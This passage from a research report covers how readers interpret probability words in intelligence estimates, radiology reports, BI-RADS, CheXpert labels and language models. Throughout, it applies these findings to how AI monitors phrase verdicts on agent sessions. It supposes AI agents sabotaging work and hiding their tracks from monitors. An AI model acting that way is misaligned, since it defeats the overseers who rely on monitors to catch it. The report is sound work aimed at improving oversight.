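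The experiment partly tested copying, since people in the brackets group could see the correct range. Even so, 18% of their best estimates fell outside it. Overall, readers had the most trouble with "unlikely". Answers also varied much more for the two negative phrases than for the positive ones, with standard deviations of about 21 and 13 points. This fits the earlier finding that negative phrases draw readers' attention to the event not happening.

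The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues had found the same pattern with climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a scale on which "very likely" means more than 90% and "unlikely" means less than 33%. In one of Budescu's studies, which Wintle and colleagues summarise, 21% of best estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges when readers had no guide, 19% when they had a table of the scale, and 30% when the numbers were in the sentence. In another study, people opened the table for one sentence in eight, and putting the numbers in the sentence raised the share of estimates within the ranges from 27% to 40%. A replication covered 24 countries and 17 languages.

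The climate scores were so low partly because the IPCC's scale is confusing. Many readers don't realise that "likely" covers everything above 66%, so it includes "very likely". On average, the people in Budescu's research put "likely" at 54% and "unlikely" at 44%, only ten points apart. Their politics and views on climate change also affected their estimates. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political leanings and best estimates for the intelligence sentences, perhaps because few people have strong feelings about those forecasts.

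### Words, numbers or both

If readers rely mostly on the number, the word may be unnecessary. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States, using NATO's five-step scale. On that scale "unlikely" means 10 to 40% and "likely" means 60 to 90%. Everyone first saw the scale, but some of those who would later read only words saw it without numbers. They then read a scenario involving 1,000 displaced civilians, with an analyst's forecast that half of them would survive or, in another version, die. The forecast gave the probability as a word, as a range, or as a word followed by its range. People answered with sliders that started at zero.

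The results for people who saw the full scale were:

| Measure | Word only | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reader's range inside the official range | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Best estimates inside the official range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Average distance of the best estimate from the middle of the official range | 21 points | 14 points | 15 points |
| Best estimates of 49 to 51% | 37% | 9% | 6% |

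The first measure differs from the one used in the previous experiment, because the older measure penalised readers for being precise. Someone who read "even chance" as 45 to 55% would have scored only 50% on it, even though that reading falls entirely within the official range of 40 to 60%. Mandel and Irwin had already reanalysed the data from Wintle and colleagues with the new measure, and found that scores rose but the differences between formats remained.

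Adding the word to the numerical range made no significant difference on any measure of agreement with the scale. With the word alone, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, even though everyone had just seen the scale. Rereading the scale before answering helped, but people who did still agreed with it less than people whose forecasts included the numbers.

Many of the 50% answers probably meant "I don't know". In the word-only group, 11% of people gave about 50% as their lowest, highest and best estimates, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people can't turn probability words into numbers, though the people who gave these answers were no worse at arithmetic than the rest. The scenario may have exaggerated the effect, because the forecast concerned half of the civilians, and "half" was the only proportion the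 word-only group read. Agreement still differed between the formats when the analysis left out everyone who had answered 50%.

If the monitor had written "sabotage is unlikely" in the log note to express its 10% estimate, a reader like this, who took the phrase to mean 50%, would halt a job that should have kept running.

Putting a word beside a number can also mislead readers. Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment by Knapp and colleagues (2016) on the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some people read that an effect was "common" and might affect up to 1 in 10 patients, and others read only the number. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the group that also read "common" overestimated it much more. Readers may also take the range in "likely (60–90%)" for the analyst's margin of error on that forecast, when it is the definition of "likely". An analyst who is sure that the probability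 is close to 85% can't convey that with the standard range.

Mandel and Irwin recommend replacing probability words with a number or a range specific to the case. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, instead recommend using both words and numbers when the evidence is too weak for numbers alone, partly because readers' preferences differ. They would also let writers narrow the range, for example to "very likely, between 90% and 95%". This would address the objection about margins of error as long as readers knew that the range was specific to the case.

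### Scales built from readers' own meanings

Committees usually decide what the words on an official scale mean. Ho and colleagues tried asking readers instead. In the simpler of their two methods, people give their best estimate for each phrase, and the boundary between two neighbouring phrases goes where people choose either one equally often. The other method collects more information. People indicate how well a phrase describes various probabilities, from "not at all" to "absolutely", and the boundary goes where the next phrase starts to fit better on average. (For the climate data, the researchers approximated these ratings from each person's lowest, highest and best estimates.)

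Researchers built a scale for climate reports from the answers of about 340 Americans and tested it on British and Australian readers. Depending on the method and the country, 41% to 50% of readers' best estimates fell within the new scale's ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's own scale. (The averages in the paper's text, 40% and 43%, are slightly lower than its table implies.) The researchers also built a scale for intelligence reports from the ratings of 34 Canadian analysts and tested it on 27 British analysts. With the fuller method, 79% of the British analysts' readings fell within the new ranges, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the scale used by Britain's Defence Intelligence.

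These scores slightly overstate how well the new scales work, because a reader's estimate is more likely to fall within a wide range. A scale on which every word meant 0 to 100% would score perfectly but be useless. On the new climate scale, "very likely" means 75 to 100%, whereas the IPCC's range starts at 90%.

The gain in agreement also comes with a loss of accuracy at the extremes of the scale. On average, the Canadian analysts thought "remote chance" best described a probability of 23%, slightly higher than their figure for "very unlikely" and far above the official 1 to 5%. Individual answers varied widely, but these were professionals on an intelligence course. For a monitor whose threshold for a check is 1%, the phrases at the bottom of the scale matter most, and even trained readers understand the intended meanings of those phrases least.

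### The 1976 trial of percentages

In the 1970s one agency tried numbers in its regular reports. Senior readers at the Pentagon had complained for years about phrases like "it is believed", and Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, his analysts could too. (The comparison has aged badly. According to research that Mandel and Irwin cite, 99.9% of the probability forecasts in the US National Weather Service's tweets were in words.)

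*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reconstructs the trial from declassified files. From January 1976, analysts put percentages in selected reports to show how probable a judgement was, and added a letter from A to C to show how confident they were in the source material. At the end of the trial, the agency sent questions to 750 readers and got 128 replies. Most respondents liked the percentages and said the numbers increased their confidence in the reports, but there was little enthusiasm for the letters. In July, the agency began giving percentages for all major judgements in one of its main series of reports, and dropped the letters.

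The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably, in some form, for two more years. Marchio found no document explaining why it stopped, but its main supporters had left by then, a senior Pentagon official in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Other readers had never cared much about it. When researchers interviewed 97 users and producers of intelligence for a study published in April 1977, nobody mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow. Some analysts also feared that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. Don Mathis, who wrote such reports at the time, blamed a lack of training and the agency's failure to track how often its judgements proved right.

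This is weak evidence about whether percentages work, because only 17% of the readers replied, those who cared about numbers were probably more likely to do so, and the survey asked what they liked rather than what they understood. It is better evidence that a format readers like can still disappear when nobody is responsible for it. A Canadian intelligence unit kept a similar practice going for longer. Between 2004 and 2011, its analysts put scores out of ten beside their probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, Barnes, who ran the trial, reported that staff resisted at first and then got used to it.

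### Likelihood and confidence in practice

The letters that readers disliked in 1976 were meant to report confidence, which intelligence agencies still haven't found a good way to do. A National Intelligence University paper, completed in 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, describes the difficulties. An earlier version of ICD 203, from 2007, instructed analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about what qualified a judgement for each level. All of them looked mainly at source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be trying to deceive the analyst.

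Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow sentences that gave both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 a deputy director ordered that the most important reports put the two in separate statements, and the 2015 directive extended the rule to everyone. Separating them can't help much if writers don't agree on what a confidence level means. According to the paper that ODNI released, the confusion continued, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

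The prominent 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme confused likelihood with confidence, even though it began by carefully defining both. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, found that its main judgements used "confidence" 19 times to express how probable something was, and never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgement. The estimate concluded "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme. Friedman and Zeckhauser ask whether that put the chance that Iran was pursuing a weapon nearer to 20% or 60%, which the estimate does not specify.

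Likelihood and confidence are different: anyone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that high confidence in this sense means new information would change the estimate very little. This definition is more practical than "good sources" because a reader can act on it. In the case of the deleted log, opening the backup could move the monitor's 10% estimate close to zero or close to 100%, so confidence in that estimate should be low, and the reviewer should check the backup.

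Probability and confidence are still connected. The paper that ODNI released gives an invented example in which analysts say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another but that they have low confidence in this judgement, and it calls the combination nonsensical. Good evidence can support any probability, including 50%, but poor evidence can't justify one close to 0 or 100%. A monitor's report of "almost certainly benign, low confidence" must therefore contain a mistake, which software could detect without any information about the session.

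### The case for words

Intelligence reports have rarely expressed probabilities as numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that only 16 (4%) of 379 declassified US national estimates from 1964 to 1994 described any probability with numbers, even counting phrases like "close to even" as numbers.

Kent called the colleagues who opposed his scale "poets", but he admitted they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too. These readers take a general impression from a report, and a writer's effort to be exact is lost on them. Broniatowski (2019) makes a similar case from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people base decisions more on the gist of information than on its exact details. For example, the reader of the log note correctly understood that it meant 10%, but found that reassuringly low and closed the case. The words "too high to ignore" would have conveyed the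 gist better.

The more common argument against numbers is that they look more precise than the knowledge behind them. An analyst who says 30% may have no reason to prefer it to 25% or 40%, while "unlikely" doesn't imply that precision. Writers also find words easier and more natural to use, and some may like them because a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong. Readers mostly prefer numbers, so the format writers choose often suits writers better than readers.

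Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that analysts can't choose the right word on a scale without first estimating a probability, so they might as well report it. If the estimate is shaky, they can say so in a separate statement of confidence. In the Iran estimate, analysts judged it "unlikely" that the country could make enough material for a weapon by 2013. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could mean a 10% or a 40% chance, with high or low confidence in either. Leaving out the number doesn't express doubt about it, because readers will supply their own.

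Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that readers who are bad with figures may misunderstand them. They argue that training and practice can reduce both problems, whereas the faults of words are inherent. In the experiment with the displaced civilians, the interpretations of people with weaker number skills matched the official meanings less well, which Mandel and Irwin take as a reason to doubt that official scales of words help such readers. Numbers are also somewhat ambiguous, since "30%" can mean exactly, roughly or at least 30%, but the range of meanings is much narrower than 20 to 80.

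The objection about gist is harder to answer because these experiments measured whether readers inferred the intended probability, not how they used it. Collins and Mandel suggest that writers could state the recommended action as well as the number, but none of the experiments on intelligence scales tested that combination.

### An AI as the sender

None of these experiments used verdicts from an AI. The results about readers probably carry over, since people who read "unlikely" in a monitor's verdict start with the same understanding of the word as people who read it in an analyst's report. A company that publishes a glossary of its monitor's terms should expect few reviewers to open it. Printing the numerical probability in every alert would work better.

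The arguments about writers mostly don't apply to AI monitors. A monitor can be set up to give a percentage without years of persuasion, and a required field in its output will remain when the manager who asked for it changes jobs. The disagreement among Kent's board members over what a probability word meant can't arise when a single model writes the verdict, but a company that runs several monitors, or replaces one with a newer version, could end up with the same disagreement about "unlikely". A single model may also use the word inconsistently.

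The argument about false precision changes for AI monitors because they produce enough verdicts to check their probabilities against outcomes. An analyst may make a few dozen important forecasts a year, on questions that never recur in the same form. A monitor that writes thousands of verdicts a day will soon have assigned a 10% probability of misconduct to 1,000 sessions. If that estimate is accurate, about 100 of those sessions should turn out to involve real misconduct. If 300 do, the company can correct the figure. This is the record-keeping that Mathis found lacking at the DIA. It is difficult because someone has to find out what really happened in each session. Synthetic attacks can't fully replace that work, since the researchers who plant them decide how common misconduct is in the test.

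The number of verdicts also affects readers, but nobody measured how. People in these experiments read one forecast or eight. A reviewer who reads hundreds of alerts might learn what "unlikely" means in a particular monitor's alerts, or might stop noticing a figure that is nearly always small.

For AI monitors, the scales would need new steps at the bottom. Analysts write about wars and weapons programmes, where a 3% chance is remote. Most sessions that a monitor reviews are harmless, and the differences that matter are between probabilities below 1%. At 5,000 sessions a day, a 1% chance of sabotage in each would mean about 50 real cases a day, and a 0.1% chance about five. The lowest step in ICD 203, "almost no chance", starts at 1%, so the scale has no term for 0.1%. If reviewers checked every session with at least a 1% chance of sabotage, every phrase on the scale would trigger a check.

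## Hedged findings in hospital imaging reports

A radiologist examines a patient's scan and writes a report, which the referring doctor uses to decide what to do next. Surgery, laboratory tests or time often reveal the true diagnosis later. Researchers can therefore compare a report's wording with what doctors did and what was wrong with the patient, whereas the experiments on intelligence reports measured only how readers understood the words.

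Wording makes a large difference to whether patients get follow-up imaging. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Rosenkrantz that put the likelihood of follow-up imaging at 75% for "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and at 2% for "benign cyst". The gap is a misreading if the radiologist was equally sure both times and added "tumor not excluded" out of habit or fear of a lawsuit, but not if the radiologist was less sure in the first case.

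Many radiologists use "hedging" as a term of disapproval, and they suspect each other of it. In *The rules of actionable reporting*, McCoubrie (2026) distinguishes hedging from an honest expression of doubt and quotes a definition of it as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". He also cites evidence that referring doctors don't follow 20 to 50% of radiologists' recommendations, and that they follow firmly worded ones more often.

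### How doctors rank the phrases

In 2003, Khorasani and colleagues asked radiologists and referring doctors to rank 15 common phrases by how much diagnostic certainty they conveyed. The two groups agreed poorly. According to *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, radiologists agreed most about "diagnostic of" and "unlikely", which belong near opposite ends of the list. This is consistent with readers of intelligence reports having the most trouble with "unlikely", because everyone can rank a phrase near the bottom while one person takes it to mean 5% and another 40%.

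The same paper counted certainty phrases in 5,598 abdominal imaging reports from one hospital. Of these reports, 2,071 contained at least one of 16 phrases, but only 6% of those used any of the three that doctors interpret consistently ("diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely"). "Likely" and "may represent" were the most common. Telling radiologists to use only the three consistently interpreted phrases probably wouldn't help much, because those phrases are for findings that are nearly certain or fairly improbable, and many findings fall in between.

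da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, adapted Khorasani's method at a Brazilian cancer centre, where 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors placed ten terms on a scale from 1 to 10. Agreement was again poor, with kappa values of 0.10 to 0.35. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The two groups' averages were close for most terms, which da Silva and colleagues take as a sign of a shared pattern. But radiologists on average put "suspicious" well above "possible", at 8.2 and 6.9, while referring doctors put it slightly below, at 7.4 and 7.8. Close averages are also little comfort to a patient, whose report has one writer and perhaps one reader.

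Radiologists disagree about which phrases to use for a given level of certainty. In *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019), 142 radiologists at one hospital chose their preferred phrase for each of six levels of certainty. For complete certainty, the most common choice was "consistent with", but only 45% chose it. Outside radiology, "consistent with" usually means only "not contradicted by". If a monitor writes that a missing log is "consistent with sabotage", a reader with a medical background might mistake this weak claim for a firm conclusion that sabotage occurred.

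Some hospitals have tried to standardize the words radiologists use to express certainty. Panicek and Hricak, in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe a certainty lexicon that their cancer centre developed in 2009 and includes in every report, so readers don't have to look it up. Zafar and colleagues tried training radiologists instead. They counted 82 certainty phrases in 40 reports before a teaching session and 47 in 50 reports after it, and the share of phrases expressing high certainty rose from 28% to 40%. They didn't check whether the diagnoses were correct, so the radiologists may have learned to sound surer without having better grounds.

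### The appendicitis study

*Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of CT reports with the patients' diagnoses. The study covered 983 reports on adults with suspected appendicitis, written by 39 radiologists at a large Bangkok teaching hospital between 2021 and 2025. Surgical, laboratory and clinical records showed that 393 of the patients (40%) had appendicitis.

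The researchers extracted a level of certainty from each report in three ways. First, one of them, who didn't know the outcomes, classified the wording of the impression, the short summary in which a radiologist gives a conclusion. "No evidence of appendicitis" counted as negative. "Likely", "suggestive of" and "consistent with" counted as positive, and "possible", "probable" and "cannot be excluded" as indeterminate. Unclear or mixed wording also went into the indeterminate group. (The US intelligence scale treats "likely" and "probable" as equivalents, but here they led to different labels.)

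Next, two other radiologists reread the indeterminate reports, without looking at the scans, and judged how likely the original writer had meant to say appendicitis was. They called a report negative if that likelihood was below 10%, positive if it was above 90%, and indeterminate if it was from 10% to 90% or if they disagreed.

The third method used a fixed lexicon instead of the radiologist's conclusion. The lexicon covered four findings: the width of the appendix, a thickened wall, an unusually bright wall, and signs of inflammation in the surrounding fat. Particular combinations of these counted as negative, "possible", "probable" or positive for appendicitis. The lower cut-off for width was 6 mm in one version of the lexicon and 7 mm in the other.

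The table gives the number of reports in each group and the share of those patients who had appendicitis.

| Method | Negative | Indeterminate | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 479 (0.8%) | 152 (35.5%) | 352 (95.2%) |
| Reassessed wording | 512 (1.0%) | 119 (44.5%) | 352 (95.2%) |
| Lexicon, 6 mm | 201 (0%) | "Possible": 383 (12.5%); "probable": 70 (70.0%) | 329 (90.0%) |
| Lexicon, 7 mm | 381 (2.1%) | "Possible": 211 (19.4%); "probable": 63 (76.2%) | 328 (90.2%) |

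Rereading the reports cut the indeterminate share from 15.5% to 12.0%. All 33 reclassified reports became negative, and only one of those patients had appendicitis, so the second readers had mostly understood the writers correctly. In one report on a borderline appendix, the writer stated that appendicitis "cannot be excluded", and the second readers took this to mean the appendix was normal. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues conclude that imprecise language caused a meaningful part of the indeterminacy.

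The fall in indeterminate reports may overstate the effect of wording. The first reader used only the impression and chose "indeterminate" when unsure, while the second readers could consult the whole report. Some of the fall could come from the extra text, or from undoing the first reader's caution. The second readers also reread only the indeterminate reports, so the number could not rise.

The paper's argument about surgery is weaker still. The researchers think vague wording may have led to unnecessary operations, because surgeons operated on 61.3% of patients with indeterminate reports and 3.1% of those with negative ones. But these percentages describe the groups after the rereading, which had moved patients whose reports were merely vague into the negative group. Only 16 of the 512 patients in that group had an operation. The 61.3% covers patients whose reports still looked uncertain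 to two specialists, and nearly half of them had appendicitis.

How a hospital classifies the originally indeterminate reports matters more than the rereading did. If it counts them all as positive, it misses 4 of the 393 cases and wrongly flags 115 healthy appendixes. If it counts them all as negative, it misses 58 cases and wrongly flags 17 healthy appendixes. Anyone writing a parser that has to turn a monitor's "possible sabotage" into yes or no must make the same choice, which should depend on how much harm a false alarm and a miss would each do.

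The fixed lexicon left far more cases undecided than the radiologists did, 46.1% with the 6 mm cut-off and 27.9% with 7 mm. Its accuracy came close to the radiologists' only when the researchers split its verdicts into two groups, between "possible" and "probable", which made the 7 mm version right in 90.2% of cases. The radiologists' reports were right in 92.4% when only positive reports counted as appendicitis. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues suggest that a few listed features can't replace a radiologist's overall judgment. The lexicon was also at a disadvantage because the researchers took most of the findings from the written reports and assumed that any the radiologist hadn't mentioned were absent.

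The lexicon fixed how to combine the evidence, while the second readers used their own judgement and then chose from three categories with numerical limits, so the comparison isn't evidence against structured verdicts. A monitor could similarly assess a session freely but be required to report the result in defined categories, instead of having to call sabotage "probable" whenever a log is missing and an alert is off.

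### CheXpert's "uncertain" label

Researchers who train models to read X-rays need labels for hundreds of thousands of images, and the cheapest source is the reports radiologists have already written. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a parser to extract these labels and applied it to the reports behind 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. For most of the 14 observations it covers, such as pneumonia or a fracture, the parser outputs "positive", "negative", "uncertain" or, if the report doesn't mention the observation, a blank.

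The labeller first searches the impression for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then tests each mention against a set of grammatical rules for uncertainty, then a set for negation, then a second set for uncertainty. A negation rule for "exclude" would label "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) negative, so an uncertainty rule for "cannot exclude" has to come first. Finally, the software labels a finding positive if any mention of it is positive, or uncertain if no mention is positive but at least one is uncertain.

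CheXpert's rule-based labeller marks a mention of a finding as positive if the mention matches no rule for negation or uncertainty, so it records a finding hedged in unfamiliar wording as definite. *CheXbert* (2020), which introduced a labeller that learns from examples, lists hedged and negated findings that the rules mislabelled this way. It also lists cases that the rules got right and a learned labeller got wrong.

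Irvin and colleagues tested their labeller, CheXpert, on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. They used the F1 score, which is close to 1 only when software finds most of the relevant cases and adds few false ones. For all observations combined, CheXpert scored 0.97 on finding mentions, 0.95 on negation and 0.85 on uncertainty. Hedges were the hardest part, but on uncertain mentions of pneumothorax CheXpert still scored 0.76, compared with 0.17 for an older labeller from the US National Institutes of Health.

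*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported a later, less favourable check, in which two radiologists reviewed 120 CheXpert images and each disagreed with the label on about half. In MIMIC-CXR, a similar dataset, 71 labels were disputed by at least one radiologist, and in 61 of those cases the original report supported the radiologist rather than the label. Many of these reports had therefore been right, and the software had misread them, for example by missing a negation. The sample was small, and the reviewers could only agree or disagree, not record doubt.

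The "uncertain" label covers both a radiologist's doubt ("may represent mild edema") and statements that don't settle the matter, such as "heart size is stable", which could describe a normal heart or one that has been enlarged for years. For pneumonia, more than three times as many X-ray studies are labeled uncertain as positive.

Irvin and colleagues trained image-reading models with the uncertain labels changed to yes, changed to no, left out, or kept as a separate category. They compared each model with the majority view of three radiologists on 200 X-ray studies. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

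| Condition | Changed to yes | Changed to no | Left out | Separate category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.821 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.828 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other matter) | 0.899 | 0.932 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.934 | 0.931 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

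No single way of handling uncertain labels worked best for every condition. For atelectasis, counting them as "yes" worked significantly better than counting them as "no", and Irvin and colleagues think that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually mean it is the most likely explanation. For consolidation, "yes" scored lowest, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two conditions often appear together in the phrase "may represent atelectasis versus consolidation", which the labeller marks as uncertain for both. The reviewing radiologists often decided that the finding was atelectasis rather than consolidation.

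For cardiomegaly, giving the uncertain cases their own category worked significantly better than leaving them out of training. Many of them showed borderline heart enlargement, and a model trained without borderline cases will probably classify them poorly.

A company could expect something similar from its monitors. Flags for "possible file deletion" might nearly always be correct, while flags for "possible sabotage" seldom are. A parser that treats "possible" the same way in both would then be wrong about one of them, and the company would have to check a sample of each to find out which.

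Even the experts' majority view is an unreliable standard. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports how often five radiologists agreed on CheXpert's test set of 500 cases. All five saw atelectasis in 32 cases and all five ruled it out in 200, so they disagreed on the other 268. They were also judging from the images alone. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) addresses the discrepancy between labels from reports and labels from images, and a label can match one while contradicting the other.

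### BI-RADS

Breast imaging has a fixed reporting scheme, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. US radiologists have to assign a BI-RADS category to every mammogram, according to *How to improve your breast cancer program*. The current version, in ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), links each category to an action and, where it applies, a likelihood:

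| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Incomplete | Not applicable | More imaging, or comparison with earlier scans |
| 1: Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2: Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3: Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A: Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B: Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
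| 4C: High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5: Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6: Known cancer | Not applicable | Treatment, usually surgery |

"Probably benign" has a much stricter meaning on this scale than in ordinary English, because anything above a 2% chance of cancer calls for a biopsy. By the threshold rule, a 2% cutoff treats a missed cancer as 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The monitor's note on the deleted log, "likely benign" with a 10% chance of sabotage, would be rated 4A and lead to an investigation.

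Category 0 is useful because it keeps a lack of information separate from a low likelihood. It would suit the deleted log, since opening the backup is like getting another scan. However, radiologists could misuse it to put off a decision. *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) stresses that radiologists should not choose it when a finding already looks suspicious.

Radiologists can check the likelihood ranges against biopsy results, as *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions* did for 419 suspicious findings on breast MRI scans. Cancer rates were within range in 4B (41.2%) and 4C (77.2%), but the 4A rate was 14.2%, above its 10% limit. Minichetti and colleagues include this result in a set of studies whose rates they call consistent with the BI-RADS thresholds, although the 4A rate does not fit that description. The discrepancy had little effect on treatment because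 every category 4 finding calls for a biopsy. The boundary between categories 3 and 4 matters more because it determines whether a biopsy is recommended. *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* cites a study in which 1.86% of category 3 findings after screening turned out to be cancer within two years, just under the 2% limit.

These rates are averages, so they can be right even when radiologists disagree about individual patients. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* found only fair agreement on the final category in breast ultrasound. Readers agreed well on category 5 but varied on categories 3 and 4, where the choice decides whether a patient has a biopsy or waits six months. Defining "probably benign" as a 2% or lower chance of cancer makes the term clear to the referring doctor, but it doesn't help two radiologists agree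 whether a particular lump has a 1% or 4% chance.

Reiner, Siegel and colleagues found in *Quantifying Diagnostic Confidence in Free-Text Mammography Reporting* that the text of mammography reports still contained uncertainty terms, even though the reports also used fixed category codes.

BI-RADS also covers only one kind of harm, so it doesn't need the separate field for severity that a monitor's verdict needs. Another ACR scheme sorts findings by whether a doctor needs to hear about them within minutes, hours or days. In a study McCoubrie cites, raters disagreed on 19% of these classifications, and 46% of emergency reports contained a finding that called for an alert.

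### Differences from AI verdicts

Among the patients in Bangkok, 40% had appendicitis, and a positive report was right 95% of the time. Sabotage is rare among AI sessions. If 1% of sessions involved sabotage, a monitor with the same error rates would be right in only about 23% of its positive verdicts. A reviewer who expected "consistent with" to be right as often as it is in hospital reports would trust the monitor far too much.

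It is also harder to check whether an AI monitor's verdict was right than whether a radiologist's was. A patient whose appendicitis the radiologist missed will usually get worse and come back, but successful sabotage by an AI agent may leave nothing to prompt a second look. Even in medicine the records are uneven, because surgeons remove and examine an appendix mainly when they already suspect appendicitis. Companies that investigate only flagged sessions will have a worse version of this problem, and the agent may also be hiding its tracks.

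Referring doctors know more about their case than most readers of a monitor's note know about theirs. They have usually examined the patient and seen the blood tests, and they can phone the radiologist to ask what "cannot be excluded" meant. That probably protects patients from some misreadings. A script that sorts alerts has only the text, and a reviewer who asks the monitor for clarification may get a new answer rather than an explanation of the first.

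## Tests of how language models use and read probability words

In OpenAI's chain of monitors, a reviewing model can pass a case to an investigative agent, so the first reader of a hedged verdict may be another language model. Models learned words like "likely" from human-written text, and most interpret them much as people do when tested only on their meaning. Models are less reliable when they already have an estimate of whether the claim is true, or when they have to choose hedges that match their own confidence.

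### Turning words into numbers

The simplest test gives a model a word and asks for a number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions ranging from "impossible" to "certain". The prompt explained that 0 meant the event would definitely not happen, 50 meant a coin flip and 100 meant it definitely would. In early trials without such a clear explanation, some models reversed the scale. Each model answered ten times per expression, and the researchers compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 synthesis of 20 studies of people.

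The models ranked the words in the same order as people did. Their numbers matched people's almost exactly for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and were somewhat higher for the other words. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The models' answers also varied most for this word. People's answers vary too, with some close to zero and others close to 50%.

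Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested 17 probability expressions by putting them into sentences. For example, a model read "They will probably launch before us" and gave the probability that "they" would launch first. Compared with a survey of 123 people, GPT-4's answers differed significantly for 12 of the 17 expressions and GPT-3.5's for 11. Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an account from the researchers' own university, reports that the version published in the journal npj Complexity found significant differences for 13. People took "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths.

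The gaps are far larger in Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, which compares GPT-4o with human averages pooled from earlier research. The table compares some figures from all three studies.

| Expression | People | Models | Where the model figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possible" | 37% | 51% | Average answer of 19 models to the bare word |
| "Likely" | about 67% | about 80% | GPT-4's answers for the word in a sentence |
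| "Likely" | 66% | 0% | Fitted to GPT-4o's right and wrong answers |
| "Very likely" | 85% | 36% | Fitted to GPT-4o's right and wrong answers |
| "Almost certain" | 92% | 68% | Fitted to GPT-4o's right and wrong answers |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% | Fitted to GPT-4o's right and wrong answers |

### Why the results look so different

A difference between models can't explain the gap between the two figures for "likely", because Petridis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o. In their test, it ranked the words in the same order as people did, which it could not have done if it had read "likely" as 0%.

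Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer science exam questions with hedges in its answers, then gave each expression the value that best predicted which answers were right. Their value of 0% for "likely" therefore means that GPT-4o's answers containing the word tended to be wrong. It describes how the model uses "likely" in its own writing, not how it interprets the word when reading.

The fitted values are not very reliable even as a measure of accuracy. The prompt gave GPT-4o a list of uncertainty expressions and told it to use them in its answers, so it had a reason to hedge even when it was sure. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all have a value of 0.355, and "confident", "positive" and "sure" all have a value of 0.839, which suggests that the 300 training questions contained few examples of each expression.

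The measure also explains most of the milder disagreement between the other two studies. Petridis and colleagues conclude that models follow people closely, while Tang and colleagues found significant differences for most expressions. Both can be right, because a statistically significant difference is one that is unlikely to be due to chance, and it may still be small. For "probable", GPT-3.5's median was only 5 points from the human one. GPT-4's median was 10 points from the human one for "probable" and "unlikely", 15 points away for "likely", and identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Average readings of "unlikely" differed more than this between groups of people, ranging from 19% to 48% in the experiments on stocks and climate forecasts.

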